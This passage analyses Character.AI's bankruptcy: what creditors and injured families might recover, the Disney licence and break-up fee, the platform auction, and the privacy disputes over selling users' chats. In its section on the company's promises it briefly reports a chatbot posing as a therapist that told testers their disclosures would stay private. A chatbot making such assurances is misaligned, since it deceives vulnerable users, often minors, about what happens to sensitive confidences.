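Penalties also have low priority. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, where a trustee sells everything and closes the company, fines and punitive damages are paid after ordinary unsecured claims unless they compensate for an actual financial loss. Chapter 11 has no identical rule, but a Chapter 11 plan, the document that sets out who gets paid, must give each creditor who rejects it at least as much as Chapter 7 would. The families can use that requirement to argue that penalties should be paid last. That argument is harder to make about money that a state seeks in order to repay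 consumers.

### The 23andMe ruling

A recent dispute over 23andMe, the bankrupt genetic testing company now called Chrome Holding, shows how a state can lose the right to pursue money in its own courts. This account comes from the *Restructuring & Debt Capital Solutions Group Bulletin* (2026) of Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented 23andMe in its bankruptcy.

California, 41 other states and the District of Columbia had filed claims over a 2023 cyber incident. Together they sought hundreds of billions of dollars, including at least $7.4 billion for California. On December 1, 2025, the court approved a liquidation plan with an injunction that allowed creditors to pursue their old claims only in the bankruptcy court. In May 2026, California filed nearly identical claims in state court despite the injunction.

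California argued that a bankruptcy court could not stop a state from using its regulatory powers. The trust handling 23andMe's remaining affairs replied that California had negotiated over the plan and eventually consented to the order approving it. The trust warned that it might have to litigate in as many as 42 more courts.

On July 10, 2026, the bankruptcy judge in Missouri sided with the trust and told California to drop the lawsuit or its demands for money from the 23andMe companies. The judge was enforcing the plan's injunction, not the automatic stay, so the ruling does not narrow the stay's exception for state regulators. It also does not bind Judge Shannon.

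Still, it is a warning for the states in Character.AI's case. If the company proposes a plan with a similar injunction, a state that wants its own court to decide its money claims should get an exception for those claims written into the plan. A state that consents first and sues later would probably face the argument on which California lost.

### What the unsecured creditors might receive

An estimate of what the families and the states can recover can start with Disney's $20 million and the cash from the platform sale. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning platform bid included $24.7 million in cash. The whole bid totals more than $32 million, and the rest probably includes debts that Smirks and Pangs will take over. The company's opening offer was $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities,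 according to Jones. Taking over a debt brings in no cash, but it removes a claim on the estate.

The calculation below also includes the money Character.AI already had. It assumes that the judge approves both sales, that they close on December 31 and that no secured creditor has a claim on the cash.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disney's price | $20.0 million | Announced |
| Cash for the platform | + $24.7 million | Reported |
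| Disney's advance, already paid | − $5.5 million | The states' figure |
| Cash in the bank on October 12 | + $59.4 million | Reported |
| Losses from October 12 to December 31 | − $22.4 million | Assumption: $8.5 million a month, as in August |
| Lawyers, bankers and other case costs | − $15.0 million | Assumption |
| Closing the company and resolving claims | − $5.0 million | Assumption |
| Priority wages, taxes and similar debts | − $3.0 million | Assumption |
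| **Left for unsecured creditors** | **$53.2 million** | |

The table subtracts Disney's advance to avoid counting it twice. If the whole $7.5 million early payment that Rijo reported counted towards the price, creditors would have $2 million less. The monthly loss figure may be too high because Disney now pays most of the former staff, though Character.AI may be paying Disney to lend them back.

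To estimate the claims, the example assumes $60 million in ordinary business debts, based on Character.AI's statement that its total liabilities were $50 million to $100 million. It assumes that $25 million of this is owed to Google, which began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing in 2023, and $35 million to everyone else. It also values each family's claim at $5 million. These assumptions are illustrative, and the example adds state claims later.

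| | 8 families | 28 families | 188 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families' claims | $40 million | $140 million | $940 million |
| Google's claim | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Other business debts | $35 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Total claims | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Payment per dollar of claim | 53.2 cents | 26.6 cents | 5.3 cents |
| Each family receives | $2.66 million | $1.33 million | $266,000 |
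| Google receives | $13.3 million | $6.65 million | $1.33 million |

This estimate depends most on the number of successful families. Even 188 successful families would be about one for every 11,000 US accounts registered to minors. Nobody can rule out the last column yet, though most of those children may have suffered no harm, and many families with a real injury could not prove that a chatbot caused it.

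The families' recovery depends more on how much cash Character.AI has left than on Disney's price. With 28 families, the $14.5 million that Disney still has to pay adds about 7 cents per dollar of claim. If Character.AI used up all its cash before the sales closed, the families' payment would fall from 26.6 cents per dollar to about 8. Long legal fights over the sale use up that cash and reduce what the families receive, even when the fights are about protecting children.

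The states' privacy demands create a similar conflict. On November 20 they asked the judge to keep certain sensitive data, and models trained on it, out of the platform sale. If the sale collapsed as a result and nobody else bought the platform, the payment with 28 families would drop to about 14 cents. A lower price is more likely than no sale, but it would also reduce the families' payment.

A very large state claim could reduce the families' recovery much further. If a state won a claim of $7.4 billion, the amount California sought from 23andMe, and it ranked equally with the families' claims, each of 28 families would receive about $35,000 instead of $1.33 million. A claim of that size is unlikely to survive in full, but the potential loss is why the families need penalties to rank below their claims.

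Besides unpaid bills, Google might ask the estate for part of any money it has to pay a family for harm that Character.AI helped cause. Section 502(e)(1)(B) requires the court to reject such a claim while Google's payment is only a possibility, so that the same injury isn't counted twice, once for the family and once for Google.

Creditors probably won't get all their money at once. Whoever distributes it will have to hold back enough to cover disputed claims, and a few injury trials could delay the final payments for years.

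### Suing Google, the founders and other officers

The automatic stay normally protects only Character.AI, so a family can keep suing Google while its case against Character.AI is paused. Courts sometimes extend the stay to other defendants in unusual circumstances, such as when the bankrupt company has promised to pay any judgment against them. The appeals court that covers Delaware recognised that exception in *McCartney v. Integra* (1997).

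Google could pay a large judgment in full, but the families would need to prove that Google itself did something wrong, such as helping to build a dangerous product. The early ruling that let Garcia's claims against Google proceed did not decide whether they were true. Google also settled with the five families, so it never got a final ruling in its favour.

Even a family that wins might not collect its whole loss from Google, because states differ on whether one defendant must cover a bankrupt defendant's share. In California, a defendant can generally owe all of the victim's medical costs and lost income, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Some product cases are exceptions.

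Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas are also possible defendants. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* already names both founders along with the company. Founders and managers can owe damages for harmful acts they took part in, but they are not responsible for a company's wrongs just because of their jobs. Evidence that a founder personally approved a feature despite warnings about children would matter much more than the founder's title.

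The same rule applies to later managers, including Karandeep Anand. Joining Disney would not end a family's claim against him over decisions made at Character.AI. The founders had returned to Google before many users joined, so the right defendant could depend on when a child used the platform and who was making the decisions then.

### Collecting from insurers

Insurance may be the quickest source of money, because insurers pay covered injury claims from their own funds. At least some of Character.AI's policies have covered settlements, but every policy has a limit, and those settlements reduce what is left for other claims. Under some policies, the cost of defending lawsuits does too.

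A family usually needs a settlement or a judgment against the company before it can sue the insurer, so it may ask the judge to lift the stay. California's Insurance Code lets an injured person with a final judgment sue the insurer directly for up to the policy limits. Liability policies covered by that law must also state that the policyholder's bankruptcy does not free the insurer from paying.

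A separate kind of policy often covers claims against directors and officers. The families would compete for the insurance money with the managers' defence lawyers and perhaps with the estate, if it sued the managers too. These policies often exclude claims for bodily injury.

### What the company claims are worth to the families

The estate may have its own legal claims against some of these defendants, and any money it won would go into the pool for creditors. If Character.AI proved that a former manager had caused it a $10 million loss and an insurer paid, creditors in the example with 28 families would recover another 5 cents per dollar, before legal costs.

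The releases would prevent creditors from receiving any such money from Disney or Anand. If the company sells a right to sue instead, creditors get only the sale price, and the buyer keeps whatever it wins.

Google's 2024 deal is the largest transaction that creditors might want to examine. Much of the reported $2.7 billion went to Character.AI's investors. If the company paid them with its own money and was left unable to meet its debts, creditors could argue that the investors must return some of that money. The federal period for challenging such payments covers the two years before the bankruptcy filing, so it would exclude the August 2024 deal by about ten weeks. But bankrupt companies can also use state laws, which often reach back four years.

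That claim would be difficult to win. Creditors would need to show that the money belonged to Character.AI and did not go straight from Google to the shareholders, and that the company was already in serious financial trouble in August 2024. Bankruptcy law also protects some payments for shares. Still, given the money involved, creditors should find out whether the estate keeps the claim or sells it with the platform.

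### What Purdue Pharma forbids

*Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) limits how far Character.AI's bankruptcy plan could protect anyone besides the company. Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the years before its bankruptcy. They offered to return up to $6 billion if the plan ended opioid lawsuits against them, including lawsuits by people who had not agreed to this.

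The Supreme Court rejected the plan five to four. The majority reasoned that bankruptcy frees a debtor from old debts in exchange for handing over its property to creditors, and that the Sacklers wanted a similar benefit without filing for bankruptcy themselves. The dissenters feared that victims would lose their best chance of payment. But in 2025 a judge approved a new plan in which the family promised about $6.5 billion, and only creditors who consented gave up their claims against the family.

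Character.AI's plan therefore cannot end a family's direct claim against Google, Shazeer, Anand or Disney unless the family agrees. The company can still offer extra money to families that agree, and it can settle rights that belong to its bankruptcy estate.

The Supreme Court did not say what counts as agreement. Some plans give creditors a form with a box to tick if they want to keep their right to sue, and treat everyone who leaves the box empty as having agreed. A Delaware bankruptcy judge explained in *In re Smallhold* (2024) that courts had once accepted this because a plan might have imposed the release anyway, so a creditor who disliked it had a duty to speak up.

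*Purdue* removed the basis for that reasoning by barring courts from imposing the release. The *Smallhold* judge held that creditors who never voted had not consented by staying silent, but creditors who voted without checking the opt-out box could still lose their claims. Judge Shannon does not have to follow a colleague's decision, but a family that gets a ballot from Character.AI should read the release before returning the ballot.

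### What the claimants have told the court

Few individual claimants appear in the record of the dispute over the bidding rules. Rijo reports that lawyers for Nicole Spense sent informal comments before the October 23 deadline, which lawyers often do to negotiate changes to a proposed order without filing an objection. A.D., the minor acting through a guardian, filed a public statement the day before the October 30 hearing. The formal objections came from the states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcy cases.

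An official committee of unsecured creditors could have given injured families more influence in the case. The US Trustee normally appoints one early in a Chapter 11 case, usually from the largest creditors willing to serve. The committee can investigate the company and oppose a sale, and the estate pays its lawyers, so a family on the committee would not have to pay for that work itself.

Character.AI had no creditors' committee as of October 13, according to Bot Mutiny, and probably still had none when it published the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* on November 5. The notice lists the lawyers who must receive objections. It names those for Disney and the company, but for the creditors it lists only counsel for "any" committee. Families can ask the US Trustee to appoint a committee, and the judge can order an additional one if creditors lack adequate representation.

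## The court contest over the sale and the December auction

With no creditors' committee in the case, state attorneys general and the US Trustee made most of the arguments against the sale. In October they objected to the rules for the auction, and Judge Shannon let the rules stand with some changes. In November the states objected to the two sales. As of December 6, the day before the sale hearing, the judge had not ruled on either.

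### What a stalking horse bidder does

A bankrupt company that announces an auction without a first bidder may get only low offers, or none. Buyers know it is short of time, and each must pay lawyers and engineers before deciding what the business is worth. A signed offer from a first bidder, known as a stalking horse, sets a minimum price and gives rivals a contract they can copy and improve. Character.AI needed such a bidder more than most companies because its earlier search for a buyer had failed.

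The first bidder takes a risk, because a rival can rely on its research, offer slightly more and win. It therefore asks for protection before it signs. Disney got a break-up fee of $700,000, which is 3.5 per cent of its $20 million price, and a minimum for rival bids. The $21.7 million minimum that Rijo reports breaks down as follows:

- $20 million to match Disney's bid
- $700,000 to cover the fee the estate would owe Disney
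- $1 million as the smallest improvement worth changing buyers for

The states objected that this sum ignored Disney's $5.5 million advance. Taking the advance into account, they put the break-even point for a rival bid at about $15.2 million. An $18 million bid would therefore have left the estate $2.8 million better off than Disney's, but the rules would have excluded it.

### When a court may approve a break-up fee

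A Delaware bankruptcy court does not have to approve a break-up fee just because the company thinks the fee is sensible. The governing case is *Calpine v. O'Brien Environmental Energy* (1999), from the Third Circuit. Calpine, a power company, had agreed to buy the assets of O'Brien, a bankrupt energy company, and wanted a $2 million fee plus its expenses if another bidder won. The bankruptcy judge would not promise either. Calpine bid anyway and lost to a rival, and the Third Circuit upheld the judge's refusal to award it the money.

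The appeals court treated a break-up fee like any other cost of a bankruptcy, so the bidder must show that the fee was "actually necessary to preserve the value of the estate". A fee can pass if it starts the bidding by attracting an offer that nobody would otherwise have made, or if it persuades a bidder to investigate the business and name a price that others can rely on. It is likely to fail if the bidder would have made the same offer without it.

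The Third Circuit applied the test again in *Reliant Energy Channelview* (2010), where the buyer of a Texas power plant wanted a $15 million fee. The buyer had signed its contract without making the purchase depend on the judge approving the fee, so the court concluded that the fee had not been needed to get the bid and refused it.

Disney's fee was open to the same criticism. By the time it signed the October agreement, Disney had a binding term sheet, had paid millions of dollars in advance and was hiring the engineers who knew the code, so it had good reasons to want the licence even without the $700,000 fee. But the failed search suggested that Character.AI could not easily replace Disney, and *O'Brien* recognises a first bid that sets a price in a weak market as a benefit. Delaware judges also often approve fees of around 3 per cent, so this one was close to the usual level.

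If Disney's purchase closes, the estate will not owe the fee. The fee and the minimum could still have cost creditors money by keeping a bidder away, but no bidder has complained of that.

### The October objections and the answers to them

The states filed their objection on October 23 and the US Trustee followed on October 27. Character.AI replied the same day, and Disney joined its reply. Besides the minimum bid, the dispute covered Disney's position if it lost, the terms that creditors could see, the extent of the sale and the protection of users' data.

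Rijo reported that the states argued Disney would come out ahead even if it lost the auction, because it would have both the staff and the fee. The argument is weak on the staff, since the estate could not have sold them. It is stronger on the fee, since a bidder that already has much of what it wanted has less need of a payment for losing.

The states also objected that the sale order would confirm releases and September contracts that creditors had not noticed. On the day of the hearing, Character.AI filed the rewritten sale notice that Rijo described. It gave creditors fair warning but did not change the terms.

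The states also complained that the company's motion left unclear whether it meant to sell the whole platform as well as the Disney licence, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The approved rules settled this by dividing the sale in two. Disney's bid set the floor for the licence and the company claims, and Character.AI could name another stalking horse bidder for everything else.

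The US Trustee focused on user data and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect people's privacy. According to the objection, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), the platform had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. The company had earlier claimed more than 20 million, and ending open-ended chats for minors may explain some of the drop. The data included names, dates of birth, locations, payment details and chats that might reveal users' health. The states adopted the whole objection on October 29, according to Rijo's *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (2026).

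Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, so the law did not require an ombudsman. It also said that Disney was not buying personal data, and that the company was too short of cash for a much longer process, though it would accept an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances". The point about Disney was sound, and the US Trustee agreed that Disney's bid did not appear to include personal data. But Character.AI was also offering its platform for sale, so this point did not fully answer the request for an ombudsman.

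Character.AI's claim that it was short of money is harder to assess. It had enough cash for several months, so it would not have run out by waiting a few more weeks. But each week would have cost creditors roughly $2 million, and a service with 18 employees might have lost users in the meantime.

### The October 30 hearing and the order

At the hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections. He did not require an ombudsman then, but he strongly encouraged Character.AI to consider one, according to a summary by the legal news service MLex cited in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. The company sent the judge a revised order on November 3, and he entered an order the next day.

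Disney kept its place as first bidder, its fee and the $21.7 million minimum. The main change gave everyone more time.

| Step | First proposal | November 4 order |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for bids | November 20 | November 24 |
| Auction | November 23 | December 1 |
| Sale hearing | November 24 | December 3 and 4, later moved to December 7 and 8 |

Four extra days is little time for a new bidder to examine an AI company. The extra time before the hearing was more useful because it gave an ombudsman a chance to work.

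The company also removed the paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. Disney and most of the objectors accepted the wording of the revised order, without necessarily agreeing with the result. Florida's lawyer continued to object. Rijo quotes a paragraph of the order rejecting any remaining objections to the bidding process "on the merits with prejudice", meaning that nobody could raise them again before Judge Shannon. The order set the rules for the auction, but the judge could still reject the sales.

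The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging, Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* for Oregon's Department of Justice. The US Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on November 18. Her job covers any sale of accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets.

### How many states objected

Reports give the number of objecting states as 32, 39, 40, 41 or 42. The counts differ mainly because the coalition grew and because some reports include the District of Columbia.

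| Date | Filing | States | With the District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14 | Notice about privacy and minors | 39 | 40 |
| October 23 | Objection to the bidding rules | 31 | 32 |
| October 28 | Eight more states join that objection | 39 | 40 |
| By October 30 | Florida's separate filing included | 40 | 41 |
| November 20 | Objection to the platform sale | 41 | 42 |

"40 attorneys general" and "40 states" therefore describe different groups. The membership also changed. Giella's November list of 41 states includes Florida but not Massachusetts, which had called for consumer protections on October 14, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

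Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan* gives an even higher figure, "at least 42 states and the District of Columbia", for the coalition's separate objection to the Disney sale. This probably counts the District twice, because the article names 41 states and the District.

### The platform's buyer

Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs, a Delaware company formed one day earlier, as the stalking horse bidder for its platform on November 14, the last day the rules allowed. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale would include the app, the AI models and Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks. Smirks and Pangs signed a contract on November 16, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take on some of Character.AI's debts. It owed a $1 million deposit two days later (Rijo, 2026).

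Its break-up fee would have been $350,000, again 3.5 per cent of the cash price (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The states asked the judge to refuse the fee and reject the bidder.

They objected partly because nobody outside the deal knew who was behind it. The contract named no parent company or investors, and on November 19 Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the financial backer's identity confidential. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and make it harder to compete in AI. The request was not unusual, since bankruptcy courts can protect sensitive commercial information. But the sale included users' private conversations, and an ombudsman can hardly judge how a buyer will treat them without knowing who controls the buyer.

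The secret backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm that manages the fund behind Smirks and Pangs. The US Trustee and the ombudsman had opposed the choice of bidder but withdrew their objections once they learned who the backer was. The judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Giella relays. The ombudsman had dropped only the objection to Smirks and Pangs' role in the auction and could still criticise the sale itself.

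The states also pointed out that Character.AI's top lawyer was the only employee the contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire, although the company had told the court it had no ties to the bidder. A buyer taking over a service under investigation in many states has good reason to want the lawyer who knows the cases. But a promised job can affect that lawyer's advice about which bidder to prefer, so the judge needs to know when the two sides discussed the job and what part the lawyer played in the sale.

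### The auction

At the December 1 auction for the platform, Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million. Non-cash consideration brought its total bid to more than $32 million. Immersive Holdings offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration, according to Faisal, and became the backup bidder.

The auction brought creditors $14.7 million more in cash than the opening bid. It also limited their potential loss if Smirks and Pangs withdraws, because the backup offer is only $2.2 million lower in cash.

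| | Opening bid | Winning bid | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $10 million in cash plus assumed debts | $24.7 million in cash, more than $32 million in all | Immersive Holdings, $22.5 million in cash plus non-cash consideration |
| Licence and company claims | $20 million | $20 million | None announced |

Nobody appears to have bid against Disney. Its price stayed at $20 million, and it could hardly have won at that price against a qualifying rival, which would have had to offer at least $21.7 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* names no rival or backup bidder for the technology and staff. It quotes Colin Adams, the chief executive, calling the sale process "thorough and competitive", but that was true only of the platform's sale.

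The minimum bid may have discouraged rivals, but there are simpler explanations. A company that wanted the technology could bid for the platform instead, at an opening price half of Disney's, and would own the code if it won. The company claims and the releases were worth far more to Disney than to anyone else. Another licensee would have received the code but not the engineers, who by then worked for Disney.

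The lack of a rival bidder is therefore weak evidence about whether $20 million is a fair price. An auction tests a price well when several buyers want the same thing, but this package was largely designed for Disney.

### The law on selling personal data in bankruptcy

Users' chats are part of the platform sale, and Disney gets none of them. The Bankruptcy Code has had a rule for sales of personal data since 2005, which Congress added after a dispute over Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' details, then tried to sell its customer list after it failed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 so that Toysmart would destroy the list.

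Section 363(b)(1) restricts the sale of personal data only if the privacy policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy forbids transferring that data to outsiders. In that case, the company can either make a sale that is consistent with the policy or ask the judge to approve one that is not. Before approving such a sale, the judge must have an ombudsman appointed, hold a hearing, consider the circumstances of the sale, and find that nobody has shown that it would break another law.

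Section 332 lets the ombudsman tell the judge how much privacy users would lose or gain, what costs or benefits the sale would have for them, and which alternatives would do less harm. She cannot block the sale. The US Trustee must appoint the ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing, and Thomson had nearly three weeks.

The statute is poorly suited to a chatbot company. It defines personally identifiable information as details such as a name, an email address or a phone number that someone gave to obtain a service, plus any other information that is connected to those details and could be used to contact or identify the person. A confession to a chatbot is much more private than a phone number, but it may fall outside the definition once someone separates it from the account. In this sale the chats come with the accounts, so the definition probably covers them.

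### What Character.AI had promised its users

Character.AI's policy of July 1, 2026 allowed it to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of company assets. The company took this as permission to transfer user data. The US Trustee called the clause ambiguous because it mentions disclosing data but not selling or transferring it. The ordinary reading favours the company, since a clause headed "Business Transfers" would have little purpose if a buyer could look at the accounts but not receive them.

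The US Trustee was also suspicious of the timing, since the company had updated the policy while looking for a buyer. It asked for the earlier versions and for evidence of how users had learned of the changes, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). But an Internet Archive copy of the policy dated August 27, 2025 already contained a "Business Transfers" clause with the same phrase, so the company evidently did not first add that permission in July, although other parts of the policy may have changed. Users who joined under older versions could have a better argument.

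The states relied on a different sentence, in which the company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Character.AI responds that it is selling a business that will keep operating, not selling data to a data buyer. California's privacy law partly supports that distinction, because it generally does not treat the transfer of personal information in a merger or bankruptcy as a "sale". Most users would probably not have drawn the distinction.

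The chatbots made much stronger promises. Jones recounts that in tests by two consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist told the tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Section 363(b)(1) concerns the company's policy, not replies a character invents. The replies matter more under state laws against deceptive business practices, because a teenager is far more likely to believe a friendly character than to read the terms of service.

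### The states' conditions and their November objections

In October, the states had set nine conditions for anyone taking over the platform and its data. In their notice, they asked any buyer to honour users' choices to opt out of certain uses of their data, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The states found no such duties in the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request, and it could pass the data to another company without telling users.

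As Rijo found, the contract contained promises about privacy consents, age checks, minors and dealings with state attorneys general. But Character.AI made those promises to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, and they lapse when the sale closes. They protect the buyer from undisclosed problems before it pays, but they don't protect users after the sale.

Even without such a clause, the buyer would face limits. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would still be bound by the earlier policy unless users agreed to a change. State privacy and consumer laws would also apply to Smirks and Pangs. The states' conditions would make those duties easier to enforce, because a state could prove a breach of the sale order without first arguing over which of the seller's promises the buyer had inherited.

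The states objected to the Disney sale in mid-November. Giella dates the filing to November 11, while Connecticut's release places it in the week before November 24. Their publicly reported concerns were safety, privacy and the loss of legal accountability. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the platform sale was "yet another guise to eviscerate legal liability and consumer protections".

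Their objection to the platform sale followed on November 20. The published deadline for challenging the choice of Smirks and Pangs had passed two days earlier, though parties often agree to extensions, as Character.AI had done with the US Trustee in October. The states made four main arguments about the data and the service:

- Federal law forbids companies to share the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.
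- State privacy laws require companies to tell people meaningfully what data they may sell and give them a chance to refuse.
- The chatbot service itself appears to violate state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, so its new owner would be continuing an unlawful business.
- The sale should leave out chats that users wrote as minors, other sensitive data and the models trained on them.

The first argument is the easiest to answer, because Character.AI can exclude the children's accounts from the sale. If a judge accepted the third, nobody could buy the platform without redesigning it, and a bankruptcy court is poorly placed to decide how a chatbot should work. More narrowly, the judge could make the sale conditional on compliance with the companion chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the planned closing.

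### What leaving out the under-18 accounts achieves

Character.AI's decision to keep under-18s' accounts and data out of the platform sale was the states' largest gain, but it meets only part of their request:

| Data the states wanted left out | Effect of the exclusion |
|---|---|
| Accounts of people registered as under 18 | Left out |
| Accounts of children who gave a false age | Transferred, unless the company identifies them |
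| Chats that someone wrote at 16 and who is now 19 | Probably transferred, because the user is no longer under 18 |
| Adults' chats about health, sex or suicide | Transferred with the accounts |
| AI models trained on any of these chats | Transferred |

The excluded accounts cannot stay forever with a company that is closing down, and many parents would want their children's conversations erased. But those conversations may be the best evidence of what a chatbot told an injured child, so the estate would be unwise to delete them before families have had a chance to file claims and obtain copies.

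The models are the most difficult part because deleting an account does not necessarily remove all of its data from them. A language model can sometimes repeat text it was trained on. Character.AI acknowledges in its training disclosure that it trained its models on users' interactions. Kentucky alleges in its lawsuit that these included emotional disclosures by children whose parents had never consented.

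The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022, the diet company WW International had to delete any algorithm it had built with personal information from children under 13 who used its Kurbo app. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had to destroy its facial recognition models. Both companies had agreed to those orders to settle cases about how they had collected the data. No court has found that Character.AI collected data improperly, and it would be a large step for a bankruptcy judge to order its models destroyed after a few weeks of argument.

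A narrower remedy, retiring only the models trained on minors' chats, might work. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good, the ombudsman could use them to identify the affected models, and Smirks and Pangs could then train replacements from open-weight ones. Jones argues that the judge should pause the sale of the data and models until someone has examined how the company built them. A pause would protect users better than a promise to investigate later, but creditors would lose more money.

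### What the judge must decide on December 7 and 8

As of December 6, the sale hearing had not begun and neither sale had final approval. Judge Shannon could approve both sales, one or neither. Rejecting the platform sale would not by itself end the Disney sale, because the two have separate buyers and contracts.

For each sale, the company must show a sound business reason, adequate notice, a fair price and a buyer acting in good faith. The good-faith requirement comes from *Abbotts Dairies* (1986), another Third Circuit case. The buyer had offered the bankrupt dairy company's chief executive a lucrative employment agreement, and a competitor alleged collusion. The appeals court sent the case back because the bankruptcy judge had approved the sale without deciding whether the buyer acted in good faith. Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive before the bankruptcy, and Smirks and Pangs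 has agreed to hire Character.AI's top lawyer. The judge should have evidence about how both deals came about, though neither fact proves collusion.

On the Disney deal, the judge must also decide whether to approve the September contracts together with the licence, whether the releases are a reasonable settlement of the estate's rights, and how far the injunction protecting Disney may go. The judge can consider these terms separately from the price, and could approve the licence but tell the parties to narrow the injunction. Disney would then have to accept the change or withdraw.

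The platform sale depends on whether the judge allows the transfer of user data. He has to interpret the privacy policy, consider the ombudsman's advice and decide whether any law forbids the transfer. He could then attach some of the states' conditions. In 2025, the judge in the 23andMe bankruptcy approved the sale of millions of people's genetic data to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder. The buyer had promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

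Smirks and Pangs has tried to limit the judge's choices. Its November contract requires a court order that imposes no duties on it beyond those it has accepted, and a finding that it is not liable for "any user interactions" before the closing. The judge does not have to sign such an order, but Smirks and Pangs might then be entitled to withdraw. The backup bid from Immersive Holdings weakens that threat. If Immersive accepted the judge's conditions, creditors would lose about $2.2 million in cash and any difference in the value of the non-cash terms.

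The states can raise few new points because the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* bars late objections to a stalking horse, and this bar protects Smirks and Pangs as well as Disney. The states can still press the objections they filed in November, and they may challenge changes to the platform contract, such as the higher price and the exclusion of minors' accounts.

An order approving a sale normally takes effect after 14 days unless the judge shortens the wait. If Judge Shannon signed one on December 8 and did not change the waiting period, the parties could close the sale as early as December 22. A state that wanted to appeal would need a court to halt the sale before then, because an appeal can rarely undo a completed sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

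## Was the deal a way around the lawsuits?

Judge Shannon has to decide whether Disney is buying in good faith. Critics complain more broadly that Disney took the useful parts of Character.AI and left injured children to collect compensation from what remained. Park made this complaint under the headline "Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits".

Other commentators focused on the timing and the price. Lang called the timing "remarkable" because Character.AI was in bankruptcy court ten days after its former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, started at Disney. Siegler thought Disney was getting the technology "on the cheap" in a "fire sale". Drew Gillis, in The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*, mocked Character.AI's new chief executive, Colin Adams, for calling the sale "the best opportunity to maximize value for all stakeholders".

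Officials have mostly criticized the other sale, that of the platform. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that "bankruptcy should not be used to sidestep these consumer protections". Bonta was talking about users' chats, which Disney is not buying. William Tong of Connecticut was also talking about the platform when he complained of "yet another guise" for escaping liability, though "yet another" suggests he thought the same of Disney's deal.

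The states' October objection was narrower and concerned the auction rules, as Rijo reported.

Disney plainly wants to avoid the lawsuits, since its proposed order would bar them. Most buyers of a troubled company's assets want the same, and the law generally allows it. To prove wrongdoing, critics need to show something more, such as that Disney effectively acquired the whole company, used the bankruptcy for its own ends, or paid too little, or that the deal left the families worse off.

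### Did Disney get the company in all but name?

Disney has hired most of the people who could build a new chatbot for it, and the licence would let them keep using the code they wrote. The staff and the licence are worth more together than apart, because people who already know the code could start work at once. Critics can fairly say that Disney would have most of Character.AI's ability to develop products.

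Smirks and Pangs, not Disney, is getting Character.AI's business, including the app, brand, models, adult users and income from subscriptions and advertising. It bid more than $32 million after most of the staff had left, which suggests the business was still valuable without them.

Creditors have a right to the value of Character.AI's code, but they never had a right to its staff, valuable as they were. Because Disney's licence is non-exclusive, Character.AI can raise money from the code a second time.

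Disney also had a possible use for the technology that was unrelated to the lawsuits. The A.V. Club reports that Disney had announced a plan to put users' short AI videos on its streaming service, Disney+. It had meant to use OpenAI's video generator, Sora, which no longer exists. Gillis concludes that Disney now wants to do the work itself with Character.AI's technology. That is a guess, but losing a supplier would be an ordinary reason for Disney to hire its own engineers.

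### Did Disney arrange the bankruptcy?

Character.AI was in trouble before Disney showed any interest in buying. It hired its first investment bank in August 2025, a month before Disney's cease-and-desist letter and a year before the two companies signed a non-disclosure agreement. It was already losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026, so Disney's hiring in September could not have caused those losses.

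The board had few alternatives, according to what Adams and the company's banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court. The search for a buyer had failed and computing costs exceeded revenue, so the company could either close the platform and share out the cash or try to sell the business in parts.

Waiting also cost Character.AI about $15 million between signing the non-disclosure agreement on August 19 and filing for bankruptcy on October 12, assuming it kept losing money at the August rate.

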